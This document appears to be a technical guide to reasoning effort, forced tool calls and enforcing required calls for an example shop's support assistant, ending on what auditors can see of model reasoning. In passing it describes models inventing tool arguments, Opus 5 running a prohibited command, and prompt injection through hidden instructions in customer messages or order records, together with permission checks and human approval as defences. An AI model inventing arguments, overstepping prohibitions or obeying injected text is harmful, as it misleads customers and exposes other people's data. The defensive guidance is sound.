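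Cherny then read five transcripts that a user had submitted. Every request had used `high` effort, so the lower default did not cause the errors. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made something up, including the version of a payment company's API and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny, posting as bcherny in the same forum, wrote that adaptive reasoning appeared to be allocating too little reasoning to certain turns and that his team was investigating.

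This is the most direct published evidence that serious errors can occur when a model skips reasoning, and it comes from the company that had reason to deny it. But it covers only five transcripts, which a user picked because they were bad. It does not show how often the model skipped reasoning and answered correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it.

As a temporary workaround, Cherny suggested a setting that replaced adaptive reasoning with a fixed reasoning budget. One user said it made a huge difference, while another still got poor results. Developers can't use this workaround on models that don't accept fixed budgets.

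In its post-mortem of 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company conceded three faults:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default effort was `medium` instead of `high`. Anthropic had lowered it because `high` sometimes made the tool appear frozen, and its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. It now called this the wrong trade-off. Most users had kept the lower default even after the tool displayed notices about it.
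- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. The model carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.
- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic denied ever degrading its models on purpose and said the API was not affected. The faults were in Claude Code, a related product called Cowork, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build their own agents. A developer using the toolkit could therefore have seen worse results without changing any code.

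The three faults do not explain the whole complaint. The shorter reasoning in February came before all of them. The bug and the word limit came after 23 March, when the analysis's main comparison of behaviour ended, so of the three, only the lower default effort could explain the changes measured in mid-March. The post-mortem does not mention adaptive reasoning or the turns that Cherny had examined, so it neither confirms nor withdraws his diagnosis. The commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thought the next model still had problems with adaptive reasoning and that its implementation needed work.

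OpenAI had faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. A router sent each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and users complained that GPT-5 seemed worse than the models it replaced. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had seemed much less capable because the router was broken for part of launch day. Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes. Routing messages between two models is technically different from one model adjusting how long it reasons, but in both cases a user who gets a poor answer may not know that the system used the quicker option.

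### Measuring cost and depth

The Claude Code analysis had to estimate reasoning from signatures, and it asked Anthropic to report reasoning tokens in API responses. Anthropic's API now does this in the `thinking_tokens` field, so the shop can measure its own assistant directly:

1. Collect about 200 customer messages in the proportions in which they normally arrive, together with the earlier conversation each one needs. For each message, write down what a correct answer must contain.
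2. Set the effort level explicitly and the output limit generously. A tight limit would cut off the longest deliberations and make them look shorter than they are.
3. Send each message five times at each effort level, starting from the same conversation every time.
4. For each turn, add up the reasoning tokens from every request it took, including the requests that return tool results. Record the stop reason and whether the final answer was correct.
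5. For each effort level, calculate the median number of reasoning tokens, the 95th percentile (the number that only one turn in twenty exceeds) and the share of turns with no reasoning. Then calculate the error rate separately for turns with and without reasoning.

Counting reasoning blocks instead of tokens can be misleading because progress updates can also arrive as reasoning blocks. According to Anthropic, this happens with updates between tool calls on Claude Fable 5.1, and with some of them on Sonnet 5.5 under `between_tools`. The shop should also check a few turns that contain only such updates to see whether they add to the token count.

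The table shows illustrative results for 1,000 turns at each level.

| Effort | Median reasoning tokens | 95th percentile | Turns with no reasoning | Errors without reasoning | Errors with reasoning | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `low` | 120 | 900 | 300 | 45 of 300 (15%) | 21 of 700 (3%) | 6.6% |
| `medium` | 350 | 2,100 | 100 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 3.8% |
| `high` | 700 | 5,200 | 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 980 (2%) | 2.4% |

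At `medium`, the model skips reasoning on a tenth of turns, and these turns produce 20 of the 38 errors. They go wrong ten times as often as turns with reasoning. The summary figures don't show this difference: the overall error rate of 3.8% might look acceptable, and the median of 350 tokens suggests that the model usually reasons.

The group without reasoning may be mixed. Suppose 60 of those 100 turns were thanks and greetings, all answered correctly, and the other 40 were short questions about returns. The model would then have made all 20 errors on the return questions, getting half of them wrong. Making it reason about every greeting would waste money. The shop would do better to make it reason about returns, for example by adding an instruction to the prompt or raising the effort level for those messages.

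These figures show only that skipped reasoning and errors occur together. Skipping might cause the errors, or the model might skip reasoning on a kind of question that it would get wrong anyway. Repeating an identical request helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the shop sends the boots question another 50 times at `medium`. The model reasons in 30 attempts and makes one error, and it skips reasoning in the other 20 and makes nine. Because the requests are identical, chance largely determines whether the model reasons on a given attempt, so the comparison is close to an experiment. These results would strongly suggest that skipping causes errors.

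Cost depends on the mean number of reasoning tokens, which the few longest turns can pull far above the median. If the mean is 620 tokens at `medium` and 1,500 at `high`, reasoning on Opus 5 costs $15.50 and $37.50 per thousand turns, respectively. Moving to `high` would cost $22 more and prevent 14 errors, or about $1.57 per error prevented, before counting any extra tool calls or longer replies. That may be cheap if an error means a wrongly refused refund, but an instruction about returns might prevent many of the same errors for less.

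The 95th percentile is more useful for estimating waiting times and setting output limits. At `high`, one turn in twenty uses more than 5,200 reasoning tokens. If each of those turns consisted of a single response, an output limit of 5,200 would cut off at least one answer in twenty. The limit should cover the longest reasoning the shop has seen plus the reply, and the program should handle the `max_tokens` stop reason in case a response exceeds the limit.

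The four errors at `high` are too few to support a reliable rate, and measuring rarer failures takes far more repeats. Once the assistant is live, the shop can keep recording reasoning tokens for each type of message. If return questions stop getting reasoning, the shop will see the change before it has collected enough complaints to measure the error rate. It should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, the effort level or the system prompt. Anthropic tested its word limit for several weeks without finding a problem, and discovered the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations.

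## What forcing a tool call does to the answer

On Anthropic's API, a model forced to call a tool has to write the call without reasoning first. Anthropic says it rejects forced calls on Claude Fable 5.1 because they make the call's arguments worse, yet its guide to tools still says that forcing should not reduce performance. Anthropic gives no figures for either claim. It is easier to show that forcing can lead a model to invent information. A model that has to call a tool cannot ask the user for a missing detail, and in an OpenAI demonstration, GPT-5 made one up. Forcing is therefore safest when every request needs the call and the program can check the arguments.

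### How the forced opening works

Anthropic's API forces a tool call by prefilling the start of the answer. A prefill can leave the model little room. In an example from Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, the developer prefills the start of the answer to a multiple-choice question and limits the output to one token, so the model can add only its choice.

A forced tool call relies on the same effect. Suppose the shop sends the boots question to Claude Opus 5 and forces `look_up_order`:

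1. The API writes the opening of a call to `look_up_order` at the start of the model's response.
2. The model can only fill in the arguments, so it copies 4471 from the customer's message.
3. The shop's program looks up the order and returns the result in a second request.
4. For that second request, the program sets tool choice back to `auto`, and the model replies to the customer.

If the program chose `any` in step 4, the model would have to call a tool again instead of answering. It would already have looked up the order, so it might start a return that nobody requested. However, Anthropic warned in August 2025 that changing the tool choice invalidates the cached messages, although the tool definitions and the system prompt stay in the cache.

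On older models, forcing a tool call also changed the prompt. For Claude Opus 4.1 and several other models, Anthropic listed its built-in tool instructions at 346 tokens under `auto` and `none`, but 313 under `any` and `tool`, the settings that force a call. The missing 33 tokens may have been advice on when to call a tool, which a forced call makes unnecessary.

Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 accept a forced call while adaptive reasoning is on, but they skip the reasoning and the API reports no error. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, only a fixed reasoning budget now conflicts with a forced call on models that support forcing. A developer can therefore set effort to `high`, force a call and get no reasoning before it. The only sign is a missing reasoning block, which can also happen with adaptive reasoning when a request is easy.

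Narrative, a platform that runs models for its customers, decided this was too easy to miss, so it returns an error when a customer requests both reasoning and a forced call. If the customer forces a call without mentioning reasoning, the platform accepts the request and leaves reasoning off.

The model loses only the reasoning before the forced call. Anthropic says Claude can also reason between tool calls with adaptive reasoning, so Opus 5 should be able to reason about the return window once the delivery date comes back, provided the second request uses `auto`. Forcing `look_up_order` is therefore much less risky than forcing `start_return`. To look up the order, the model only has to copy a number, but to start a return, it first has to decide whether the customer wants one and qualifies.

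### How OpenAI and Google enforce a call

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes two settings besides `required`. A developer can name one function that the model must call, or use `allowed_tools` to limit the model to some of the listed tools without changing the list. Leaving the list unchanged keeps the prompt cache intact.

OpenAI does not explain how it enforces `required`, but it describes a related technique for custom tools, which take free text instead of named arguments. A developer can supply a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid text, and the API then restricts which tokens the model can pick.

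Suppose a customer gave no order number, and the model has reached the place where the number belongs. It assigns a probability of 90% to a word such as "unknown" and 10% to all the digits together, including 3% to the digit 4. If the grammar allows only digits, the API discards the 90% and scales up the rest to total 100%, which raises the probability of a 4 from 3% to 30%. The result is a well-formed order number, with no sign that the model had assigned a much higher probability to "unknown".

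OpenAI warns of a broader version of this problem, in which a model constrained by a grammar that does not suit it can produce very long or repetitive text, or text with valid syntax but the wrong meaning. It suggests tightening the grammar, improving the prompt and the tool description, or raising reasoning effort from `medium` to `high`.

The last suggestion makes sense only if the model can reason before it writes the restricted text. A provider can therefore let a model reason freely and restrict only what it writes afterwards. Anthropic's forced opening doesn't allow this because it comes before the model can reason.

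OpenAI's models may not have this limitation, but OpenAI does not say whether they reason before a `required` call. Its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* does say that those two models were trained to use tools while reasoning, and that this improved their judgment about when and how to call tools.

A developer can check whether forcing a tool call skips reasoning by looking at the usage data returned with each response. In one example from OpenAI's *Managing Function Calls With Reasoning Models*, 64 of the 89 output tokens were reasoning. If a `required` call on GPT-6 Astra repeatedly shows zero reasoning tokens on difficult requests, forcing probably skips the reasoning on that model too.

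Google describes what forcing a tool call does but not how it works. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* defines an `ANY` mode, which restricts the model to function calls. A developer can narrow the choice with a list of allowed function names. Google Cloud also has a `VALIDATED` mode, which lets the model either call a function or reply in text.

Forcing a tool call can also fail on OpenAI's models when an application uses built-in tools. In the forum thread *Responses API allowed_tools tool_choice parameter now failing for GPT-5*, a developer posted an error from GPT-5 mini on Microsoft's Azure service, which accepted only the `auto` setting alongside tools such as file search and the code interpreter. This is one user's report about an older model, but it is a reason to test forced calls with the application's full list of tools.

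### Anthropic's two claims about quality

Anthropic objects to forced tool calls on Fable 5.1 both because the reasoning is lost and because, it says, the model would put its working into the tool arguments instead, which would lower their quality.

Suppose `start_return` has a text field for the customer's reason, where the shop expects an entry like "wrong size". A model with nowhere else to think might write that the customer said three weeks, that the window is thirty days and that the boots are probably eligible unless worn. The shop's program would save this as the reason for the return. A strict schema would not prevent this, because the field accepts any text. A field that accepts only a number can't hold such notes, so the model would have to guess.

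The explanation is plausible, since Opus 5 can also put text in the wrong place when reasoning is off. But it can be only part of the reason some models reject forced calls. Claude Fable 5 accepts them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects them even under `between_tools`, when it has no initial reasoning to skip. Skipping reasoning therefore affects the quality of the answer but doesn't make forced calls technically impossible.

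Anthropic, by contrast, says in its tool guide that testing has shown that starting with the call "should not reduce performance". The guide does not name the models or tasks that Anthropic tested, or give any scores.

The claim is also older than the models it now covers. Anthropic made it in almost the same words in August 2025, when the guide recommended Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for complex tools. Those models reasoned in a separate block only if the developer turned reasoning on, and the API rejected forced calls while reasoning was on. The tests therefore probably compared forced calls with calls that followed, at most, a short visible explanation. Anthropic still advised developers who wanted to keep that explanation, particularly with Opus, to use `auto` and name the tool in the message.

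Both claims could be true. Forcing a tool call may do little harm to the answers of a model that would not have reasoned anyway, and more harm to those of a model that Anthropic has trained to reason first. The explanation for Fable 5.1 probably applies better to Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5, since they reason by default. Anthropic has not said whether it repeated the older tests on these two models.

Narrative agrees with the more pessimistic claim. It says models forced to call a tool answer in a fraction of the tokens and give "measurably worse answers", but it does not publish the measurements.

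### Measuring the effect

A developer can measure the effect on Opus 5, which accepts both forced calls and `disabled`. Simply comparing forced calls with `auto` would mix two changes, because forcing removes the reasoning and also fixes the opening. Three conditions separate them:

| Condition | Reasoning | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | On | `auto`, with the tool named in the message |
| B | Off | `auto`, with the tool named in the message |
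| C | Off | Forced |

The difference between A and B shows the effect of reasoning. The difference between B and C shows the effect of the forced opening, including the loss of any visible explanation. The message should name the tool in condition C as well, so the wording stays the same.

The shop should use messages that clearly need the call and contain everything the model needs to make it, and count a missing call as an error. Otherwise `auto` gets an unfair advantage, because the model may reply in text to the hardest messages and leave only easy calls to score. In condition B, the shop should also watch for calls that Opus 5 writes into its visible reply, since these are caused by running without reasoning, not by `auto`.

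Scoring has to cover the content of the arguments as well as their form. For `start_return`, the shop could check the order number, the item and the reason, and flag any reason that contains deliberation. If Anthropic's explanation applies to Opus 5, deliberation should appear there more often in condition C than in condition A.

In a fourth condition, the shop could let the model prepare by adding a field called `evidence` to `start_return`. The field would ask for the delivery date and the relevant return rule, and the shop would instruct the model to fill it in first, so that each later argument would depend on those facts. The field's wording matters because Anthropic warns that a parameter asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation or supporting evidence instead. On Opus 5, Anthropic labels such refusals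 `reasoning_extraction`.

### Invented arguments and calls that do not fit

OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* shows a forced call going wrong. OpenAI gave GPT-5 two tools, one that returned the current weather and one that returned a forecast for a chosen number of days. The system prompt told the model not to make assumptions about arguments and to ask when a request was ambiguous.

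When tool calls weren't forced, GPT-5 mostly followed that instruction. It asked for a location when a user wanted to know today's weather. When another user asked about "the next x days" in Glasgow, it asked how many days the user meant.

OpenAI then asked for a weather report for Toronto and forced GPT-5 to call the forecast tool. GPT-5 requested a five-day forecast, although the message did not mention a number of days. When OpenAI sent the same message without forcing, GPT-5 called the current-weather tool, which does not need that number. Forcing had therefore made the model use a different tool and invent the number of days. Both calls also specified Celsius, but the tool definitions told the model to infer the unit from the location.

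The demonstration used one run for each setting, so it cannot show how often GPT-5 invents arguments. It does show that an instruction not to guess does not prevent the model from inventing them when it has to complete the call. OpenAI presents the result as expected, and says that forcing the function leads the model to make assumptions about how to use it.

Models can also make questionable calls when tool choice is automatic. After the first user named Glasgow, GPT-5 called both tools and set the forecast length to one day. One day is a fair reading of "today", but the user had no obvious need for the forecast as well as the current weather.

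Models also differ in how they handle missing information. In June 2026, Anthropic recommended Claude Opus 4.7 for ambiguous requests because it asks for clarification, and warned that Haiku models may infer missing parameters. A forced call prevents the model from asking first, so a developer who pays for the more careful model loses part of that benefit. Forced calls are also open to misuse, because the model cannot decline in words before making the call.

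For the shop, an invented order number could be worse than an invented forecast. Suppose a customer asks, "Can I return my boots?" without giving a number, and the program forces `look_up_order`. The model might write 4452, which is another customer's order number. The database returns that order, and the assistant tells the customer when the other customer's parcel arrived. Neither the API nor the shop's program reports an error.

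The shop can prevent this by checking that the order belongs to the signed-in customer. It can also have the program supply the order number instead of the model, for example when the customer has opened the chat from the page for order 4471. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows.

The schema should also let the model leave a field empty. OpenAI's strict mode requires the developer to mark every field as required, so a field that accepts only a string will always contain a string. The developer can add `null`, a value that stands for "nothing", as a second accepted type. The model may still invent an order number, but if it returns `null`, the shop's program can ask the customer for the number instead of searching the database.

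Under `any`, the model also needs a tool it can call when none of the ordinary ones fits. A customer who asks whether the shop sells boot polish needs neither a lookup nor a return. The shop could add a tool called `ask_or_answer`, which takes a message for the customer as its argument. The model could then satisfy `any` without acting on an order. But `any` would no longer guarantee a lookup, because the model could choose the new tool even when it should have checked the database.

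### When forcing is worth the risk

The argument for forcing a tool call is that it guarantees the model will make the call. Under `auto`, a model that made the right call in 500 tests may still skip it the next time. With `look_up_order` forced, the model must request the lookup before it answers, however confident it is and whatever a customer's message says. A hidden instruction in that message could still influence the call's arguments.

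A forced call is also easy to test, because the program can check whether the response contains a call to the named tool and treat anything else as a fault. The shop can then focus its testing on the call's arguments and on what the model does with the result. Someone who later reviews a wrong answer will at least know that the model requested the order.

The program should still handle incomplete calls. Anthropic notes that a response can reach its output limit partway through a tool call, in which case the program has to repeat the request with a higher limit. Forcing a call also does not guarantee that the model will read the result correctly. The model could look up order 4471, receive the right delivery date and still miscount the days.

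Whether the guarantee is worth having depends on how many requests need the call. Suppose 700 of 1,000 customers give an order number and need a lookup, while the other 300 give no number. Under `auto`, the model misses 3% of the necessary lookups and invents an order number for 2% of the other customers. The results under three policies would be:

| Policy | Missed lookups | Lookups with an invented number |
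|---|---|---|
| `auto` for every message | 21 | 6 |
| Force `look_up_order` for every message | 0 | Up to 300 |
| Force it only when the message contains an order number | 0 | 6 |

Forcing a lookup on every message is a poor way to fix an occasional missed one. In these illustrative figures, it prevents 21 errors but could cause nearly 300 new ones. Forcing a lookup only when the program recognises an order number prevents the same 21 errors without adding any. If the program fails to recognise the number, as it may when a customer writes "order forty-four seventy-one", the message falls back to `auto`.

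Forcing makes more sense when every input needs the same call. Anthropic's migration guide for Fable 5.1 shows a forced request with a tool called `record_summary`, which only returns a document's summary in a fixed format. Every document should produce a summary, and the tool does not spend money or change an order. The shop could use a similar tool each night to label finished conversations by topic, with "other" as one of the allowed labels. On Haiku 5.5, a forced call would guarantee each conversation a label and avoid the cost of reasoning, but on Fable 5.1 the shop would need a substitute for forcing.

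## How to make sure a required tool call happens without forcing it

On models that reject forced calls, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, no API setting guarantees a tool call. Developers who forced calls only to get data in a fixed format can use structured outputs instead. Other applications need the action itself, such as an order lookup before any answer about a return. Instructions make that call likely, but only the application's code can guarantee it, either by holding back the answer until the lookup has run or by running the lookup itself. Code can also block actions that must never happen.

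### When only the format matters

The shop's nightly labelling job is the easy case because it doesn't need to run a function. For jobs like this, Anthropic recommends JSON outputs, a setting that makes the reply itself follow a schema. The shop would declare a `topic` field and list the labels it accepts. The model then has no tool call to skip, and it can reason about the conversation before it writes the label.

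If the shop's program already expects a tool call, it can keep using one. Anthropic's replacement for the forced `record_summary` request sets tool choice to `auto`, uses a strict schema, and ends the message with an instruction to call the tool with the result. This takes fewer code changes than switching to JSON outputs, but the model can still reply in text. JSON outputs are better when the program needs only the data.

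Neither method covers every request. Organisations that encrypt their data with their own keys can't use strict schemas or JSON outputs on the Fable models, so they have to ask for the format in the prompt and validate the reply themselves. Fable 5.1 runs safety classifiers, automatic filters that can decline a request. If they decline one, the response has the stop reason `refusal` and may not contain a label.

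Some uses of `any` are also about format. In *Tool choice*, a tutorial that now runs on Claude Haiku 5.5, Albert (2024) builds an assistant that can reach customers only by text message. He gives it one tool that sends a message and another that looks up a customer, and he sets `any` so that it never replies in plain text. On a model that rejects `any`, the program could send the model's plain text as a text message.

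A schema can't ensure that the model looks up an order. If the shop requires a `delivery_date` in every reply, a model that has not looked up order 4471 can still write a date in the right format. Adding a `policy_checked` field doesn't help, because the model can write `true` without checking anything.

### Naming the tool in the prompt

The simplest way to get the lookup is to ask for it. Anthropic advises developers to state in the prompt when a tool applies, and says that Fable 5.1 follows explicit tool instructions "reliably", without giving a rate. The shop could write, "Call `look_up_order` before answering any question about an order." This instruction adds only a few tokens and lets the model reason before the call, which avoids the drop in the quality of tool arguments that Anthropic attributes to forcing. It doesn't guarantee the call, however, since the model may decide that it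 already knows the answer.

Albert's sample runs on Haiku 5.5 show what can happen without such an instruction. He wanted a program that scored the sentiment of tweets, but he deliberately sent the tweets without explanation and offered two tools, a calculator and one for recording sentiment scores. In one tweet, the writer celebrated an incredible meal, and the model replied by asking what they had made. Its reasoning included a note that the user had not explicitly asked for sentiment analysis. In another, the writer asked readers to guess how many cats they had after adopting two more, and the model called the calculator. Both responses were sensible given the messages, but Albert had not told the model what the application required.

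Four other runs used a system prompt with an instruction to search the web only for questions the model could not answer confidently. The model searched for the winners of the latest Miami Grand Prix and Super Bowl, and answered from memory about the colour of the sky and the 2022 Super Bowl. All four choices were reasonable, but four runs are too few to show how often the model would choose well. The rule would also work badly for the shop, because a model can be confident about a return window that the shop changed last week.

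The tool's description also affects whether the model calls it. Anthropic recommends at least three or four sentences, covering when to use the tool and when not to. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, a tool that the model never calls may share its name with another tool or have a schema that is too generic. Example inputs can make the intended use clearer, and a simple one adds about 20 to 50 tokens.

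Developers should test the instruction again whenever they change models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists search triggering (when the model decides to search) among the behaviours that developers moving from Fable 5 may need to adjust for.

### A system message for the current turn

A developer can give the instruction more weight by putting it in a system message inside the conversation. In Anthropic's example, which is much like the boots question, a customer of an electronics store asks whether they can return headphones they have opened. After the customer's message, the store's program adds a system message saying that the application requires a call to `search_help_center` on this turn. It tells the model to begin with that call and not to reply with text only.

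According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude treats user messages as coming from the end user and system messages as coming from the developer, and the system message takes precedence if they conflict. A lookup required in a system message should therefore still happen if a customer writes, "Don't look anything up, just say yes or no," although the model can fail to follow the instruction. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so "The application requires a lookup" should work better than "ignore what the customer wants".

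At Fable 5.1's input price of $10 per million tokens, a 50-token message costs a twentieth of a cent. The program adds the message at the end of the conversation, so everything before it stays in the cache. If the program edited the main system prompt instead, the API would have to process the whole conversation again.

By default, the message stays in the conversation, and the model sees it again on later turns. Anthropic's beta option `clear_at: "next_user_message"` hides it from the model once a later user message arrives, and the API counts a returned tool result as a user message. In the shop example, the model would stop seeing the instruction to begin with a lookup once the program returned the delivery date. The program must still send the hidden message unchanged with every later request, because deleting it counts as editing the conversation.

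The API rejects these messages in some places, such as at the start of the conversation or between a tool call and its result. On Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a system message placed right after a tool result may have no effect, because Anthropic trained these models to resist instructions hidden in tool results and they can mistake the system message for one. If the shop needs an order lookup followed by a policy search, it should ask for both right after the customer's message.

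Older models may not accept mid-conversation system messages. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, they work with Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family, according to AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*. Other models return a 400 error.

### Checking the response and retrying

The shop's program can check whether the model followed the instruction. It should search the whole response for a call to `look_up_order` with the right order number, not just any tool call. In two of Albert's programs, the code looks only at the last part of the response, which could miss the required call if the model made several. In another of his runs, he forced the sentiment tool for the tweet about cats, and the model called it and then the calculator, so the last part of the response was the calculator call.

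If the lookup is missing, the program can discard the reply and resend the request, perhaps with a firmer system message. It could instead keep the reply in the conversation and ask for a correction, but the model might then imitate that reply and skip the lookup again.

The retry should leave earlier turns unchanged. On some models, the API checks that nothing before a reasoning block has changed since the model wrote it. A program that edits old messages or changes the list of tools before retrying will get a 400 error, and resending the same request will produce the same error. According to Anthropic, the check applies to every account on Fable 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

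If Fable 5.1 skips the lookup, the program can also retry with a model that still accepts forced calls, such as Opus 5, by sending it the same conversation with `look_up_order` forced. Opus 5 would have to make the call, but without reasoning first. Anthropic explains that the API also removes Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks before passing the conversation to Opus 5. Losing them hardly matters for copying an order number, but it could matter for a call that depends on earlier planning. Once the result is back, Fable 5.1 can take over again.

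A retry requires a second response and makes the customer wait longer, but only on turns that fail the check. The check itself delays the text on every turn, because the program can't show any until it knows whether the model has made the call. If a shop streams replies as the model writes them, the customer will already have seen the unsupported answer by the time the check fails.

### How many missed calls remain

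How much a retry helps depends on why the model skipped the call. Suppose the shop has 200,000 turns a month that need a lookup, and the model makes the call on 99.5% of them, missing 1,000. If the failures are random, the retry also fails 0.5% of the time, so about 5 lookups are still missed.

But some messages may lead the model to skip the call every time. For instance, if a customer states the delivery date, the model may not look it up. If half of the failed turns fail again, 500 missed lookups remain, a hundred times as many. If the wording of those messages is the cause, further retries won't help much, and the program would have to change something, such as the instruction or the model.

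The shop can estimate how many failures persist by saving failed turns and resending each one. If 50 out of 100 fail again, the true share is probably between about 40% and 60%. That would leave 400 to 600 missed lookups a month, so the optimistic figure of 5 would be wrong.

Even if the model makes the call in all 3,000 trials, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model that fails at a rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* trials in a row. For 3,000 trials, this probability falls to 5% when *p* is just under 0.1%, and it is lower still at higher failure rates. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate limit.

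| Trials with no missed call | Highest plausible failure rate | Missed lookups in 200,000 turns at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | 5 |

A single missed call in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or roughly 320 missed lookups.

These limits assume that the trials are independent and that the test messages resemble real ones. If the shop sends 30 messages 100 times each, it also gets 3,000 trials, but it has tested only 30 wordings. Even if all 30 pass every time, nearly 10% of real customer messages could still make the model skip the lookup.

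### Holding back the answer until the lookup has run

If the shop can't accept even five unsupported answers, its program can hold back each reply until its own log contains the lookup. This works with any provider's model. The code that queries the database writes the log entry, so the model can't pass the check just by claiming to have looked up the order. The program looks for an entry with the right order number, from the current turn, with a successful result. If there is none, it retries. If the retry fails too, it shows the customer a message that the order couldn't be checked, or passes the conversation to a member of staff.

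This guarantees that the program looks up an order before any customer receives an answer about it, but some customers may not receive an answer. In the illustration, the 5 or 500 remaining failures would each leave a customer waiting for staff. The shop also can't stream these replies, though the program can display a fixed message such as "Checking your order" in the meantime.

The guarantee depends on how the program decides which replies need a lookup. It should use facts it can check, such as whether the customer gave an order number or opened the chat from an order page. If it required a lookup for every reply, it would block replies that don't need one, such as "You're welcome". If it left the decision to the model, any reply the model wrongly classified as not needing a lookup would get through without one.

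### Having the application run the lookup

The shop can also stop relying on the model to make the call. When a customer opens the chat from the page for order 4471, the program can query the database first and send the delivery date to the model along with the question. The lookup then happens every time, and the model can answer in one response instead of two. The program can also calculate the last day for a return, so the model doesn't have to count the days.

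The drawbacks are some unnecessary lookups, a few more input tokens and extra code to detect when a lookup applies. This method works best for reading data when the program already has the arguments. It is harder to use for a policy search, because the program would have to write the search query, although a shop with a short return policy could include the whole policy every time. It is unsuitable for `start_return`, because an order number doesn't show whether the customer wants a return.

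The method fails when the program doesn't recognise the order. If it recognises the order in 98% of the 200,000 turns in the illustration, the other 4,000 still depend on the model. At 99.5% compliance, the model would miss 20 lookups, compared with 1,000 if it handled every turn. The real number could be higher than 20, because messages the program can't interpret may also be harder for the model.

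The developer must also choose where to put the data. Anthropic warns against copying tool output, documents or web pages into a system message, because Claude treats that text as instructions from the developer. An order record might include a delivery note written by someone outside the shop. If the record were copied into a system message, Claude would treat any instruction hidden in the note as the developer's.

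Anthropic allows system messages for facts the application has observed itself. A sentence the program builds from a date field, such as "Order 4471 arrived on 2 November", seems to fit that description, but the full record does not. Anthropic recommends keeping outside text in tool results, but a tool result has to answer a call, and here the model hasn't made one. The shop could put the parts of the record it needs in the user message, clearly marked as data.

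### Blocking calls that must not happen

Preventing a call is easier than ensuring one, because the shop's program runs the tools and can always refuse to run one. An instruction alone isn't enough to prevent a call, as Opus 5 showed when it used a prohibited command at Anthropic.

Setting tool choice to `none` still works on models that reject forced calls. It is useful when the model only has to write, such as for a closing message after a return. But it would also block the order lookup, so the shop can't use it to block only returns.

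To block only `start_return`, the shop can withdraw that tool. Editing the tool list would lose the cache and could invalidate earlier reasoning blocks. Anthropic offers a beta alternative, a `tool_removal` entry in a system message, which withdraws the tool from that point on and leaves the original list unchanged.

The shop could also hide `start_return` at first by declaring it with `defer_loading: true`. The program would offer the tool only after confirming that the order is eligible. The model might still try to call a tool it hasn't been offered, so the program should reject any such call.

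The program checks permissions when it receives a call. Before it runs `start_return` for order 4471, it confirms that the customer is signed in, that the order is theirs, that it arrived within the last thirty days and that no return exists already. If any check fails, the program sends back an error instead of running the call, and the model can explain the error to the customer. A hidden instruction might lead the model to request a return, but it can't change the delivery date that the program reads from the database.

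These checks take time to write, and they fail where the rules have gaps. For example, checks on `start_return` achieve little if the model can also start a return through a general tool that writes to the shop's database.

Some tools run on the provider's servers, so the shop's program cannot decline the call, and the developer depends on the limits the provider offers. According to Anthropic, developers who use its hosted agents have been able since August 2026 to restrict which websites the search and fetch tools can reach. They can also set a spending limit, and a session that reaches it pauses.

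Organisations with Claude Enterprise can have their own security server allow or deny each prompt before the model processes it. The server checks prompts in Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, but it doesn't check the model's tool calls, so it can't replace a permission check.

Human approval suits actions that the shop can't easily undo, such as a large refund. The program stores the proposed call, shows it to a member of staff and runs it only if they approve. Staff should see the order record and the exact arguments as well as the model's explanation, because the explanation may be convincing but wrong. Their approval should apply only to those arguments, so that a $40 refund can't be changed to $400 after approval.

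Reviewing 500 returns a day at one minute each would take more than eight hours, and reviewers who approve nearly everything may stop reading carefully. The shop could rely on permission checks for ordinary returns and send staff only the refunds above a certain amount, unless the law requires a person to review more of them.

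## What an auditor can see of the model's reasoning

The shop's permission checks and approvals show what the model did with order 4471. If the model wrongly refuses the return, an auditor will also want to know why, which is much harder to establish. Only the provider can read the full reasoning. The developer can get a summary by asking for one in advance, and an outside auditor usually sees only what the developer kept. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they restrict what developers can do with reasoning partly to prevent copying, and both have tightened their rules for recent models.

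Even with full access to a model's reasoning, an auditor could not be sure why it gave its answer, because the reasoning may omit whatever determined that answer. Auditors therefore have to rely mainly on the application's own log.

### What the provider, the developer and the auditor can read

The provider can read all of the reasoning because its own servers generate it. The developer, here the shop, receives a reasoning block. In Anthropic's API, the block's `signature` field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the shop can store and send back with the next request but can't decrypt. An outside auditor, such as a consultant the shop has hired or a regulator looking into a complaint, receives nothing from the API and depends on the provider and the shop.

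| Material | Provider | Developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Can read it | Cannot read it | Only if the provider grants access |
| Summary of the reasoning | Can read it | Can read it after asking for it in the request | Only if the developer asked for it and kept it |
| Progress updates | Can read them | Can read a short version on some models | Only if the developer asked for them and kept them |
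| Encrypted block | Can decrypt it | Can store and return it | Can hold a copy but not read it |
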